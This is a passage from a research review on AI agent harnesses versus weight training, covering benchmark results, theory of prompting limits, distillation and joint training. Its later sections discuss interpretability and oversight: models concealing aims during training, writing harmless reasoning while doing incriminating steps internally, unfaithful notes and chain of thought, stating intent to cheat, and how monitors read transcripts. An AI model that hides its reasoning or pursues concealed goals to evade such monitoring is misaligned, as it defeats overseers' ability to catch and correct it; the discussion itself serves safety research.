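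Like Starace, they found that a harness's effect depends on the model. On GAIA, switching from the general harness to Open Deep Research improved some models' results and worsened others'. On ScienceAgentBench, a self-debugging harness lowered every model's cost and raised its accuracy. Claude models did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench in Claude Code, which is consistent with the idea that training a model and harness together improves performance, although the data aren't enough to confirm it.

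The largest gap comes from a game benchmark. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) published two scores for the model on the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. ARC-AGI-3 gives more points for using fewer actions, so some of the 37-point gap may come from levels that Astra completed with the Standard harness but in more actions. Even so, a test with only the Standard harness would have greatly underestimated what these weights could do.

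### Similar success at very different prices

On coding tasks, the harness may affect token use more than success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. Tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

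Each harness also had its own typical failures, which were the same for both models. Agents in Goose mostly failed because they reasoned badly. In OpenHands, they failed to verify their work or ran out of turns, and in OpenCode they idled until time ran out. So agents in two harnesses can pass at nearly the same rate but fail for different reasons.

These results help explain METR's. METR gives its agents millions of tokens per task, so doing the same work for a fortieth of the price does little to improve a harness's result. ReAct and Triframe also let the model run commands and see the results, which may be most of what a strong coding model needs. How a harness manages context could matter much more in the long games of ARC-AGI-3.

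The effect of harnesses on coding may also have changed over time. Starace cites scores of 33% and 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, depending on how much effort went into getting the best out of it. That gap of about 29 points is much larger than the 8 points in Vats and Golev's experiment. But the models, tasks and harnesses all differ, so the two figures don't establish that harness effects are shrinking.

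### Will better models make harness work obsolete?

The argument that they will goes back to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looked back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first built their own understanding of the problem into their systems, which helped in the short run. Later, the built-in knowledge became an obstacle, and general methods that could use more computing power overtook those systems.

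Applied to agents, this suggests that planners, critics and retry rules are temporary. They encode someone's idea of how to do a task, and training on enough tasks should eventually produce something better. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made this argument in a 2025 interview on the *Latent Space* podcast. He said that before reasoning models, developers built complicated systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. Reasoning models made much of that unnecessary, and he expected them to replace the remaining scaffolds too. Opus 4.5's failure to abandon a bad plan in Claude Code looks like a small example of structure that gets in the way.

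Sutton's argument applies less well to harnesses that nobody designs by hand. He named search and learning as the two general methods that keep improving with more computation, and a harness can use both. Automatic harness evolution is therefore closer to the methods he favoured than to the ones he criticised, even though the weights stay fixed.

Gundlach and colleagues expect harnesses to stay as important as they are now or become more so. They think it is less likely that stronger models will build whatever tools they need and no longer require an elaborate harness. A stronger model can use tools and divisions of labour that would confuse a weaker one, so each new model may make new harness designs worth trying. Guo and colleagues similarly think that training more of an agent's behaviour into the weights changes what the harness should do but doesn't eliminate the harness.

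Starace predicted that frontier models would depend less on the harness than weaker ones. Within the Claude family, this was right on Level 1, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, it stayed between 22 and 28 points. Both sides would be partly right if a harness stops mattering on tasks the model can do without it but still helps on tasks at the edge of the model's ability, which get harder with each new model. Three models from one family, in harnesses with different tools, are too little evidence to establish this. A better test would run each new model in both last year's harness and the current one, with identical tools, on tasks hard enough that the model still often fails.

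## What can a harness add that training cannot absorb, and the reverse?

Theory partly answers whether training could eventually teach a model to do everything its harness does for it, and whether a good enough harness could make further training unnecessary. Several experiments from 2026 also show what happens when researchers train a model, improve its harness, or do both.

### A fixed model can run any program

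The strongest claim about a ceiling is that a given model would fail some task no matter which harness it used. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows that computability alone gives no reason to believe this.

A language model reads a limited number of tokens at a time, so there are only finitely many inputs it can receive. On its own, it is therefore no more powerful than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, to an external memory that stores pieces of text under names. The harness repeats a simple cycle:

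1. It fetches the current prompt from a memory slot called "op" and fills in any stored values the prompt refers to.
2. It sends the prompt to the model.
3. It searches the reply for assignments, such as setting a slot to 1, and carries them out. One of these puts the next prompt in "op".
4. It starts again, unless "op" now contains the word "halt".

The program consists of 15 prompts, one for each state of a small universal Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and can carry out any algorithm if given the right starting tape. In the first state, for example, the machine leaves the current symbol unchanged and moves one place to the right, then switches to the second state if the symbol was 0 or stays in the first if it was 1. With 15 states and two symbols, there are only 30 cases to check. If the model answers correctly in all 30, it will run the machine correctly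 for as long as the memory lasts, without any change to its weights.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) criticizes this result for needing separate code to pass information between the model and the memory. It argues that existing language models can be computationally universal without external memory.

Either way, we can conclude little from the result about whether an agent can improve itself. The model in this construction only follows one simple rule at a time, which a few lines of ordinary code could also do. All the skill is in the program, which a person wrote. An agent improving on its own must find the right program, and universality doesn't establish whether it ever will or how many attempts it would need. A program also can't supply missing facts, as the SimpleQA experiment showed.

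### What a prompt can't change inside the model

Most harnesses add text to a language model's context and rely on the model to behave differently as a result, rather than using it as a processor for someone else's program. How much this text can change the model's behavior depends on how the model combines information from different positions in its input.

It does this in attention layers. At each position, an attention layer gives every earlier position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the information stored there. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) analysed the effect of putting extra material in front of the input. The extra material can be an ordinary prompt or a learned prefix, which is a set of numbers that training adjusts directly and that needn't correspond to any words.

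Suppose a layer gives two words of the input weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Then someone adds a prefix that attracts half of the attention. The weights become 0.3 and 0.2, with 0.5 on the prefix, so the first word still gets one and a half times as much attention as the second. In general, if the prefix attracts a share α of the attention, the new output is

(1 − α) · old output + α · prefix value.

The prefix can shrink the layer's old output and push it in some direction, but unlike a change to the weights, it can't make the layer attend more to the second word than to the first. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out skills a model already has but may fail on tasks that need new patterns of attention.

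This calculation assumes that the prefix doesn't change the representations of the two words that the layer receives. That is true in the first layer, but in later layers the prefix has already altered those representations, so the attention pattern can change too. The result is therefore a strict limit for one layer, but only a reason to expect difficulty in a deep model. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a related result for single-layer transformers with fixed weights, constructing two examples that share a token and showing that no prompt can make the model produce the right output for both.

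Later results are more favorable to prompting. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), Petrov and colleagues themselves showed that learned prefixes can make a suitable transformer approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (2024) showed that one fixed transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. These results don't contradict the limit on a single layer, because the theorists could choose weights that make prompting powerful, while a developer using an ordinary pretrained model has to work with the weights it already has.

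*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a simple case in which the weights limit what prompting can do. A small model learns to predict coin tosses, where each coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0% to 100%. The new task uses only two kinds of coin, for instance some that land heads 20% of the time and others 80%. The ideal predictor would treat only those two values as possible. Example tosses can narrow the model's estimate toward a single value, but can't restrict it to exactly two. Learned prefixes improved the model's predictions without reaching the ideal, while changing the weights allows more flexibility.

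### Finding a path by asking about one step at a time

Training has limits too. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves that a simple harness can solve a problem that a certain kind of trained model can't, even when the model inside the harness does almost nothing.

The problem, called reachability, is to decide whether you can get from a start point to a target point by following one-way arrows between points. For an agent, the points could be situations and the arrows possible actions. For example, suppose there are six points, A to F, with the arrows A→B, A→C, B→A, C→D, D→F and E→F, and we want to know whether A leads to F.

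In the harness, the model only answers questions of the form "is there an arrow from this point to that one?" The harness runs breadth-first search, which explores outwards from the start and records every point it has reached:

| Points to explore from | Questions asked | New points found | Reached so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | B, C | A, B, C |
| B, C | 6 | D | A, B, C, D |
| D | 2 | F | A, B, C, D, F |
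| F | 1 | none | A, B, C, D, F |

After 14 questions, the search has nowhere left to explore. F is on the list, so the answer is yes. If the target had been E, which is not on the list, the answer would have been no. For N points, the search needs at most N² questions, and its memory grows only in proportion to N.

Now suppose a model must read the whole graph and answer directly. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it computes in a fixed number of sequential steps however large the graph is. Complexity theorists compare such models to TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows, whose size grows at most polynomially, and whose gates can take majority votes. Such a circuit can easily look up a single arrow. But reachability is among the hardest problems in a class called NL, so a TC⁰ circuit that solved it could be adapted to solve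 every problem in NL. Most theorists believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it, so the theorem assumes that NL is not contained in TC⁰.

A short chain of thought doesn't take the model beyond TC⁰. Gai and colleagues let the model write a number of tokens proportional to log n, where n is the input length. With a two-symbol alphabet and an input of length 1,023, that could mean 10 tokens, or 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can check all of them at once with only two extra layers of gates, which TC⁰ allows. If the model can write 1,000 tokens, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible chains, and this argument no longer works.

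That is the main reason the theorem has little bearing on today's leading agents. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and a model with enough tokens could run the search in its chain of thought, keeping the list of reached points as text. The theorem also doesn't cover models whose depth grows with the problem. Adding weights to a model of fixed depth wouldn't let it solve graphs of every size, but a larger model may handle all the graphs that come up in practice. And the theorem doesn't rule out a trained model using a harness. It shows only that a fixed number of layers and a short chain of thought can't replace repeated calls with a memory between them.

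### Can a model learn to do its harness's work?

To test whether such limits matter in practice, Gai and colleagues recorded what a model did inside a harness, then trained a second copy of the model to reproduce the whole transcript without the harness. Training a model (the student) to imitate another system (the teacher) is called distillation.

The first experiments used transformers of about 0.7 million weights on two tasks: completing strings of nested brackets and solving small Sokoban puzzles, where the player pushes a box onto a target. One harness explored promising moves with A* search, a standard path-finding method. Another backtracked when a verifier judged that the model had made a mistake. Students of the same size, trained on transcripts from these systems, performed well below their teachers. Twenty times more transcripts barely helped, and longer training and a different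 mix of puzzles did not help either.

Larger students did better. With A* search, the gap to the teacher shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as the student grew, but with the backtracking harness, the largest students overtook their teacher. A simpler rule that deleted the last few tokens and tried again was also easier to learn.

Longer reasoning helped too. In an arithmetic task with 20 operations, the researchers trained a model to write out only the first steps of each calculation, and varied how many it wrote. With few steps, the model did much better inside a harness. Its accuracy without the harness rose sharply between 18 and 19 steps, and with 19 or 20 it matched the harness. The comparison favored the harness unfairly, because the harness used a perfect checker to identify correct steps. The backtracking experiments have the same problem, since the student lacked the verifier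 that guided its teacher. Part of the gap may therefore reflect missing information rather than a lack of capacity.

The final test had no verifier. Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights, solved competition mathematics problems with its reasoning mode switched off. The harness sampled several independent solutions from the model, then used the model to combine them in groups until one remained. The largest version sampled 64 solutions and used 85 model calls per problem.

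| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, one attempt | about 31% |
| Qwen3-1.7B trained on the transcripts, one attempt | about 36% |
| Qwen3-1.7B in the harness, 85 calls | 43.6% |

Training more of the student's weights made little difference, but a student with 4 billion weights outperformed the harness. A larger model is better at mathematics to begin with, so its result doesn't show that it learned the harness's strategy. Still, developers can sometimes get the same benefit from a bigger model as from a harness.

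The student used far less compute than the harness, since it made one attempt and the harness made 85 calls. A single attempt also has to fit in the context window. Gai and colleagues tried a similar harness on QED-Nano, a 4-billion-weight model trained with RL to write Olympiad-level proofs. Five to seven calls gave no clear gain over a single call, but 40 calls did give one. The full transcript of those 40 calls ran to about 1.4 million tokens, while the model's context window held only 262,000. A student can't learn to reproduce a transcript more than five times as long as its context window. A harness avoids this limit because each call needs only part of the work in its context.

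### A trained model depends on the harness it practised in

If a model improves by practising in one harness, some of what it learns may be specific to that harness. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) measured how much in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*. They used RL to train Qwen3.5-2B on simple web tasks. At each step, the model saw the instruction, the state of the page and a list of possible actions, and chose one action. They then changed how the harness presented this information but kept the content, actions and rewards the same, so the best action in every situation also stayed the same.

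| Presentation | Preferred action changed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | – | 85.0% |
| Actions shown as a list | 9.2% of situations | 86.0% |
| Action codes permuted | 25.3% | 67.6% |
| Action codes reversed | 30.0% | 68.2% |
| Action codes shifted | 27.7% | 57.1% |
| Fields in reverse order | 52.0% | 19.2% |

Reversing the order of the fields made the agent fail on most tasks. The model is small and had been trained with only one layout, so a frontier model trained in many environments would probably do better. Still, the experiment shows that a trained skill can depend on details of the harness that have nothing to do with the task.

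It also suggests a way to separate what a harness offers from how well a particular model uses it. Mu and colleagues write an agent's performance as

J(θ, S) = C(S) − M(θ, S).

J is the task reward minus a penalty for moving away from the untrained model, so it isn't a success rate and can be negative. It equals C − M, where C is the harness's ceiling, the highest J that any model could get with it, and M is the mismatch, how much this model loses by choosing worse actions than the ideal model would. In the original layout, C was 0.438 and M was 0.015, so J was 0.423. With the fields reversed, C was still 0.438, but M rose to 0.484 and J fell to −0.046.

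Training in a given harness can only reduce the mismatch M, whereas changing the harness can affect both M and the ceiling C. A better harness may therefore look worse at first. In one case, a new harness let the agent make two clicks in a single decision. This slightly raised the ceiling, but the mismatch rose about ten times as much, and the trained agent completed fewer tasks. After further training in the new harness, the agent did better than before the change, and better than a copy given the same amount of extra training in the old harness.

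According to the formula, an agent retrained in a new harness beats the original agent if its remaining mismatch is smaller than the new harness's ceiling minus the original agent's performance. If the original scored 0.42 and the new ceiling is 0.45, for instance, the remaining mismatch must be below 0.03. Mu and colleagues retrained agents after nine harness changes that had made them worse but, by this test, could still lead to a gain. In the seven cases where the new harness had a higher ceiling than the old one, the retrained agents all outperformed the originals. In the other two, the ceiling was lower and retraining produced no gain. The size of the initial drop was a poor predictor of the eventual gain.

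Most of the harness experiments described so far tested new harnesses with fixed weights. An automatic optimizer that works this way will reject any harness that would be better only after retraining. That is the right decision for someone who can't change the weights, but a developer who can retrain the model may miss the best combination of harness and weights.

On real coding tasks nobody knows the ideal action, so C and M are much harder to measure. Mu and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as a substitute for the ideal and compared five coding harnesses around a fixed Qwen3.5-9B. Success on Terminal-Bench Lite ranged from 47.9% to 64.1%, and ranking the harnesses by estimated C − M gave the same order. But the estimates for the top two were almost identical and came from only three tasks, so the match may be partly luck. The lowest-scoring harness, DeepAgents, needed nearly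 three times as many model calls as the best one, Terminus-2. The mismatch per decision was similar in both, so DeepAgents seems to have done worse mostly because it gave the model more decisions to get wrong.

### Training a model and its harness together

An obvious remedy for mismatch is to improve the model and the harness together. Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, first tried alternating between training one and training the other. On ALFWorld, the success rate rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and finally 31.5%.

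To see what had gone wrong, they took one harness from the middle of the run and tested it with an earlier and a later version of the model.

| Model | No learned harness | Same learned harness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Later | 48.0% | 31.0% |

Most of the decline was in the model itself, which got much worse even without the harness. But the harness also lowered the later model's score by 17 points, compared with 4 for the earlier model. In one game, the agent had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. The later model succeeded in 14 turns without the harness. With the harness, it cleaned the sponge, but a bug kept the harness from registering this, so the harness kept prompting the agent to find and clean the sponge until it reached the 50-turn limit. The earlier model succeeded despite the same bug. Wu and colleagues suspect that training in a faulty harness also gave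 the model bad habits, which would explain why removing the harness didn't restore its performance.

The paper's own method, JoMoHa, trains two models at once. One writes a harness as a program, and the other attempts the task with it. Both learn by RL from the outcome. Several adjustments help them keep pace with each other. For example, the model that attempts the tasks gets three updates for every two the harness writer gets, and an attempt counts for more in training if it is still typical of how the other model behaves.

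| What the researchers trained | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|
| Only the harness writer | 80.5% |
| Only the task model, without a learned harness | 89.5% |
| The task model, with harnesses from an untrained writer | 90.5% |
| Both, without the adjustments | 88.5% |
| Both, with the adjustments | 97.0% |

Training both models without the adjustments worked no better than training the task model alone, so the benefit depends on how well the two models stay matched. In a separate test with fixed weights, the trained task model solved 91.5% of games without a learned harness, 92.5% with the writer's initial program and 96.5% with its later one. The later program therefore added five percentage points, but most of the task model's ability was in its weights.

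JoMoHa's advantage over other methods was smaller on WebShop, where it reached 45.8%, and on DBBench, a set of database tasks, where it reached 68.0%. Each score was about two points above the best competing method. Wu and colleagues took most of the competing scores from an earlier paper, so differences that small are uncertain. The controlled comparison on ALFWorld is stronger evidence, but ALFWorld is an old and fairly easy benchmark, and a gain there may not carry over to harder work.

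### Moving useful habits into the weights

A harness can also help temporarily during training. *Harness-S* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to fix a weakness of GRPO, which learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails. Before training, a language model edits the original harness into many variants, each designed to prevent a particular kind of failure. During training, the agent makes eight attempts at each task in the original harness. If all eight fail, several language models vote on which variants might help, and the agent makes eight new attempts, each in a different variant. These replace the failed attempts in training. *Harness-S* then tests the trained agent in the original harness alone.

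The table shows average success rates for Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion weights, on AppWorld, SWE-Gym (software engineering tasks) and DBBench. "Chosen harness" means the voting models picked one variant for each task.

| Weights | Harness at test time | AppWorld | SWE-Gym | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 31.9% | 17.5% | 56.9% |
| Original | Chosen | 45.4% | 23.8% | 66.8% |
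| Trained by GRPO | Original | 49.0% | 22.5% | 64.0% |
| Trained with variants | Original | 56.9% | 28.8% | 71.0% |
| Trained with variants | Chosen | 61.5% | 32.3% | 72.7% |

Changing only the harness did slightly better than ordinary GRPO on two of the three benchmarks and slightly worse on AppWorld. A 9-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Neither method clearly wins in this comparison, one of the few that start both from the same model. However, the comparison didn't match the two methods' budgets, and the harness-only agent had help from the language models that wrote the harness variants and chose between them.

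Training with the variants beat both, even after the researchers removed the variants. Extra attempts explain only part of the advantage, because the agent reached 51.9% on AppWorld when it made its eight additional attempts in the original harness, compared with 56.9% when it trained with the variants.

The trained agent picked up habits that the variants encouraged. On AppWorld, it looked up how an app's functions work before first using them in 68% of runs, up from 23%, compared with 38% after GRPO. In one training task, a variant helped it recover a Venmo account by reading the emailed code, resetting the password and checking that the new one worked. Later, in the original harness, it did the same for an Amazon account. The agent trained with GRPO requested a code but never changed the password.

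These findings seem to conflict with those of Gai and colleagues, whose student models couldn't match their harnesses. This is probably because the harnesses did different kinds of work. A model can learn to look up documentation or check a result within a normal attempt, but combining 64 independent solutions takes much more computation than a single short attempt allows. The training methods also differed. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues trained the model by RL on its own attempts, while the student models imitated transcripts.

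Training reduced the agent's need for the harness variants but didn't remove it. On AppWorld, choosing a variant for each task added 13.5 percentage points before training and 4.6 afterwards. The voting models ranked the original harness first on 1.5% of tasks before training and 22.5% afterwards. The agent also did better than the GRPO-trained agent in Claude Code and OpenClaw, two harnesses it had never used. However, it scored lower in both than in the harness it had trained in.

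### Training an agent to reflect

Developers can train a model to write notes about past attempts. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) trained the model that writes the notes and kept the agent's weights fixed.

An actor attempts the tasks, and a reflector reads a batch of three or five attempts and rewrites the actor's instructions. Both were Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion weights. Unlike in Reflexion, the actor then faces new tasks and gets only one attempt at each.

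The reflector learns by GRPO. For each batch of attempts, it writes several sets of instructions. The actor retries the batch with each set, and the average score becomes that set's reward. Repeating the same tasks could train the reflector to write down their answers, so Shalev and colleagues prompt it to write instructions that will help on future tasks. To check that it had learned to reflect and hadn't just memorised good advice, they tested it on kinds of task it had never seen. On ALFWorld, for example, it trained on tasks such as cleaning and heating objects, and the test tasks involved cooling an object or finding two of them.

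The trained reflector beat the untrained one on most of the new kinds of task, both there and in MiniHack, a set of small grid-based games. It sometimes also helped on the benchmark it hadn't trained on. So when an ordinary model's notes fail to help on new tasks, as they often did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the cause may be poor note-writing rather than a limit on what notes can do. The method needs tasks that the actor can repeat exactly, but only during training.

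Reflection can also be one of the agent's own actions during a task. *LOONGREFLECT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a search agent two extra actions. One summarises what the agent has established, what is missing and what might be wrong. The other returns to an earlier point, removes the failed line of work from the context and keeps a short note of the lesson.

Rewarding only the final answer gives the agent little guidance on when to reflect or backtrack, and rewarding every reflection might teach it to reflect too often. The method therefore combines ordinary GRPO with a teacher that has access to the whole run, including abandoned lines of work and the final outcome. The teacher gives hints about whether to continue or go back, without revealing the answer, and the agent learns from these hints only on the tokens where it reflects or backtracks. This worked better than RL from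 outcomes alone on mathematics and on questions that require several searches.

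## What happens to interpretability when learning moves into the weights?

Training can teach a model habits that a harness used to supply, such as reading an app's documentation before using it. Once the habit is in the weights, it is no longer written as text that an inspector can read. The inspector has to infer it from the model's behaviour, its written reasoning, or its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input.

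### One habit in the weights and in a file

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the habit was hard to catch because no test score fell sharply and a single mention in an answer is harmless. It became obvious only over several generations of models.

The main source was ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. That is roughly 80 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. To find the cause, OpenAI had its coding agent Codex compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained creature words with outputs that didn't. Gizmodo reports that one reward signal favoured outputs with creature words. The goblin mentions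 had also spread to responses outside the Nerdy personality, possibly because later training reused some of the rewarded outputs. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward.

OpenAI could trace the habit because it had the training outputs and reward signals, which someone with only the finished weights would not have had. Dropping the reward changes future training but doesn't remove the habit from a model that already has it.

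Suppose a fixed-weight agent had picked up the same habit and saved it as a note: "Users like playful answers, so compare bugs to goblins." The inspector could find the line with a text search, use the edit history to see which update added it, and read the transcripts from that update to learn why. The inspector could then delete the line and rerun the same prompts. If the goblin comparisons disappeared, the note was the cause.

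In the notation used earlier, everything a prompted agent has learned after 100 updates is the difference between S₀ and S₁₀₀, which a person can read. For a trained agent, it is the difference between θ₀ and θ₁₀₀, a set of changes to billions of numbers. Few of these numbers mean anything on their own, and a single unit in the network may respond to unrelated things such as dogs and cars. The advantage of text shrinks as the harness grows, because an 18,000-token playbook or 500 lines of evolved code takes much more work to check than a few lines.

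Knowing which reward produced a trained habit may not reveal what the model learned. OpenAI's alignment researchers describe training a model to believe that its grader prefers one style of Python loop. If the model then writes more loops in that style, it may be trying to please the grader, it may have inferred that the user also prefers the style, or the training may have made the style come to mind more easily. The researchers test these explanations by putting the grader in conflict with another authority, such as the user, and seeing which one the model follows. Someone inspecting a saved note can at least read a stated reason, although it may be wrong.

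### The case for agents made of readable steps

In 2023, most agents were a simple loop around a model like GPT-4. Some researchers argued that building powerful AI this way was safer than training a model end to end, which means adjusting all its weights towards a final outcome. Christiano (2023) made this argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, at the request of the evaluation team that later became METR.

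The agents Christiano had in mind consist of many calls to a language model. Each call does a task people understand, and the calls exchange text people can read, so people can see what the system is doing and intervene at many points. At every step, the model chooses an action that a person would rate highly given the goal, so developers don't need to define a measurable target that the agent could exploit. The structure also adds capability, so a weaker model can be just as useful. This matters to Christiano because he thinks a complex model optimized end to end is more likely to behave well in training while concealing other aims.

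He claimed only that, at a fixed level of capability, relying on readable structure is safer than relying on a larger model. He also excluded systems in which the model calls are just "cogs in the Turing machine", which describes Schuurmans's construction almost literally. Each of its 15 prompts is easy to understand, but reading all of them reveals nothing about the program on the tape.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a more detailed version of the argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are language agents. Each agent stores its observations, goals and plans as ordinary sentences. A program selects the important ones and gives them to the language model, which writes a plan for the day. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, wakes up wanting to run in a local election and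 spends the day winning people over. An observer who wonders why he is talking to so many neighbours can read his goal and plan.

They contrast this with agents whose goals can be inferred only from behaviour. In one experiment, researchers used RL to train an agent to open chests with keys in an environment with many chests and few keys. When they tested it with many keys and few chests, the agent also collected keys for their own sake. Its behaviour in training had been consistent with both opening chests and collecting keys as goals. A language agent's goal is written down, and the model can work out that spare keys are useless for it.

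Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimate how much this could reduce the risk of a catastrophe in which humans lose control of artificial general intelligence. They start from four probabilities proposed by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The four factors are the chances that (1) safe systems are much harder to build than similarly capable unsafe ones, (2) some systems then seek power, (3) this permanently disempowers humanity, and (4) the result counts as an existential catastrophe. Dividing the first and third by ten and halving the second lowers the estimated risk by a factor of 200, to about 0.0005. Halving the first and third and cutting the second by a quarter lowers it by a factor of about 5, to about 0.019. The authors chose these reductions for illustration, so the calculation makes their view precise but isn't evidence for it.

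Yum later objected, in 2024, that systems that are easier to align are also easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini shares some of this concern but replies that the original argument was only about humans losing control.

### The unreadable model inside

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that nobody can fully interpret the language model at the centre of such an agent. They compare it to a human brain. We explain people's actions by their beliefs and plans, without tracing their neurons.

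The comparison works only if the written plan governs the agent's behaviour. They consider a future model with goals of its own, which might write a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly serves those goals. They think this is unlikely because the model isn't told that its outputs control an agent. Its weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so it could carry out a long-term scheme only by leaving information in the agent's memory, where people could find it. A weaker and more trusted model could also check every plan.

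The first reason no longer holds for leading agents, because their agent training has given them plenty of opportunity to learn that their outputs become actions. The second reason is stronger, since anything that a fixed-weight agent learns in one episode and uses in another does have to pass through its saved text. But a goal that was already in the weights doesn't need to be written down, because it would be present in every call. A commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's online version also asked how the design would handle attacks on the base model, a problem for which Christiano had earlier proposed only solutions with substantial drawbacks.

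### Would end-to-end training keep the steps readable?

Another objection is that the less safe kind of agent would outcompete the safer kind. In the comments on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, predicted that more end-to-end training in complicated environments would be the fastest way to improve agents, and that the resulting agents would be hard to audit. He thought training models to give short answers already encouraged them to plan internally, and he expected their written reasoning to become less faithful as they improved.

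Christiano disagreed about the likely path. He thought models benefited from reasoning at length mainly because they copied how people reason in writing, and guessed that end-to-end optimization would make at most a marginal difference. Even if models were trained with RL on task performance, he expected them to use reasoning steps and tools that people could at least superficially follow. But he accepted that the chain of thought for any given question would become less faithful over time, since a stronger model can answer without it.

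Both were partly right. End-to-end training has made much more than a marginal difference, for example in AppWorld. But the trained models still do much of their reasoning in readable language, and they use command lines and search engines designed for people. This supports the reply that end-to-end training doesn't automatically make an agent unreadable, though it doesn't establish that what the agent writes reliably reflects what it is doing.

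### Readable is not the same as faithful

A text is legible if a person can understand it, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the behaviour. A saved lesson can be legible and still misstate why an earlier attempt failed, as Zhao and colleagues' annotators often found. It can also raise the agent's score by encoding an unsafe shortcut, which Tang and colleagues report is true of many apparently useful updates. A reviewer might catch such a shortcut, but only if the lesson describes it openly.

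Even a correct lesson may have no influence on the agent. To test for this, researchers can change one lesson in S to get S′, then compare

π_θ(a | c, S) with π_θ(a | c, S′)

in the same situation c. If the probabilities of the possible actions a don't change, the lesson isn't affecting the agent there. This test needs no access to the weights, and anyone who controls the harness can run it.

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) reports experiments of this kind. An agent's behaviour reliably changed when researchers tampered with the raw transcripts in its memory, but the agent often carried on as before when they tampered with condensed lessons. It also sometimes misread the lessons it did use. The paper attributes this to vague summaries, biases in how the underlying models process them, and tasks the models could already do from prior knowledge. This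 fits GPT-5.6 Luna's chess games, in which it ignored nearly all the relevant artifacts it had saved.

This complicates auditing, because a short list of lessons is the part of the memory a person is most likely to read. The raw transcripts influence the agent more, but they may run to thousands of pages.

Training can make an agent use its notes more consistently. In *EvolveR* (2025), an agent distils its experience into a library of written principles, and training then teaches it to apply them. People can still read the principles, but what the agent has learned about how to respond to them is in its weights. Training could lead the agent to treat a principle differently from how a human reader would, so an inspector would still need to change the principle and observe how the agent behaves.

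The reasoning a model writes during a task can be unfaithful too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who added hints to prompts, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini weren't very worried, partly because GPT-4 didn't make the same mistake when they tried similar prompts, and partly because language agents wouldn't receive biased prompts. The second reason seems weak now that agents read web pages, customer messages and their own old notes, any of which can contain a suggestion.

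### Why trained models reason in readable text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the chain of thought can be useful despite these problems. A transformer's fixed depth, which made reachability hard when it answered directly, also limits how far it can reason without writing. Information can return from a later layer to an earlier one only if the model writes a token and then reads it, so any sufficiently long chain of reasoning steps has to pass through the text.

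A model needs to think out loud on difficult tasks, but may do so only out of habit on easier ones. Monitoring is more reliable when the model needs to write out its reasoning, because it can drop a habit without losing the ability to do the task. Even then, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. A model could give ordinary words private meanings, or write down harmless steps and do the incriminating ones internally. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly use words as people do because they learned from human writing.

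RL can make an agent's chain of thought more revealing than that of a prompted ReAct-style agent with fixed weights, so the prompted agent isn't necessarily easier to monitor. A chat model without reasoning training is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless in its written thoughts as in any other output. RL that scores only the final result doesn't directly reward the chain of thought for looking good, so a model trained this way may plainly state that it intends to cheat. A monitor, usually another language model that reads the transcript, can use such statements to catch more misbehaviour than it could from the actions alone.

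### How training can make the reasoning less informative

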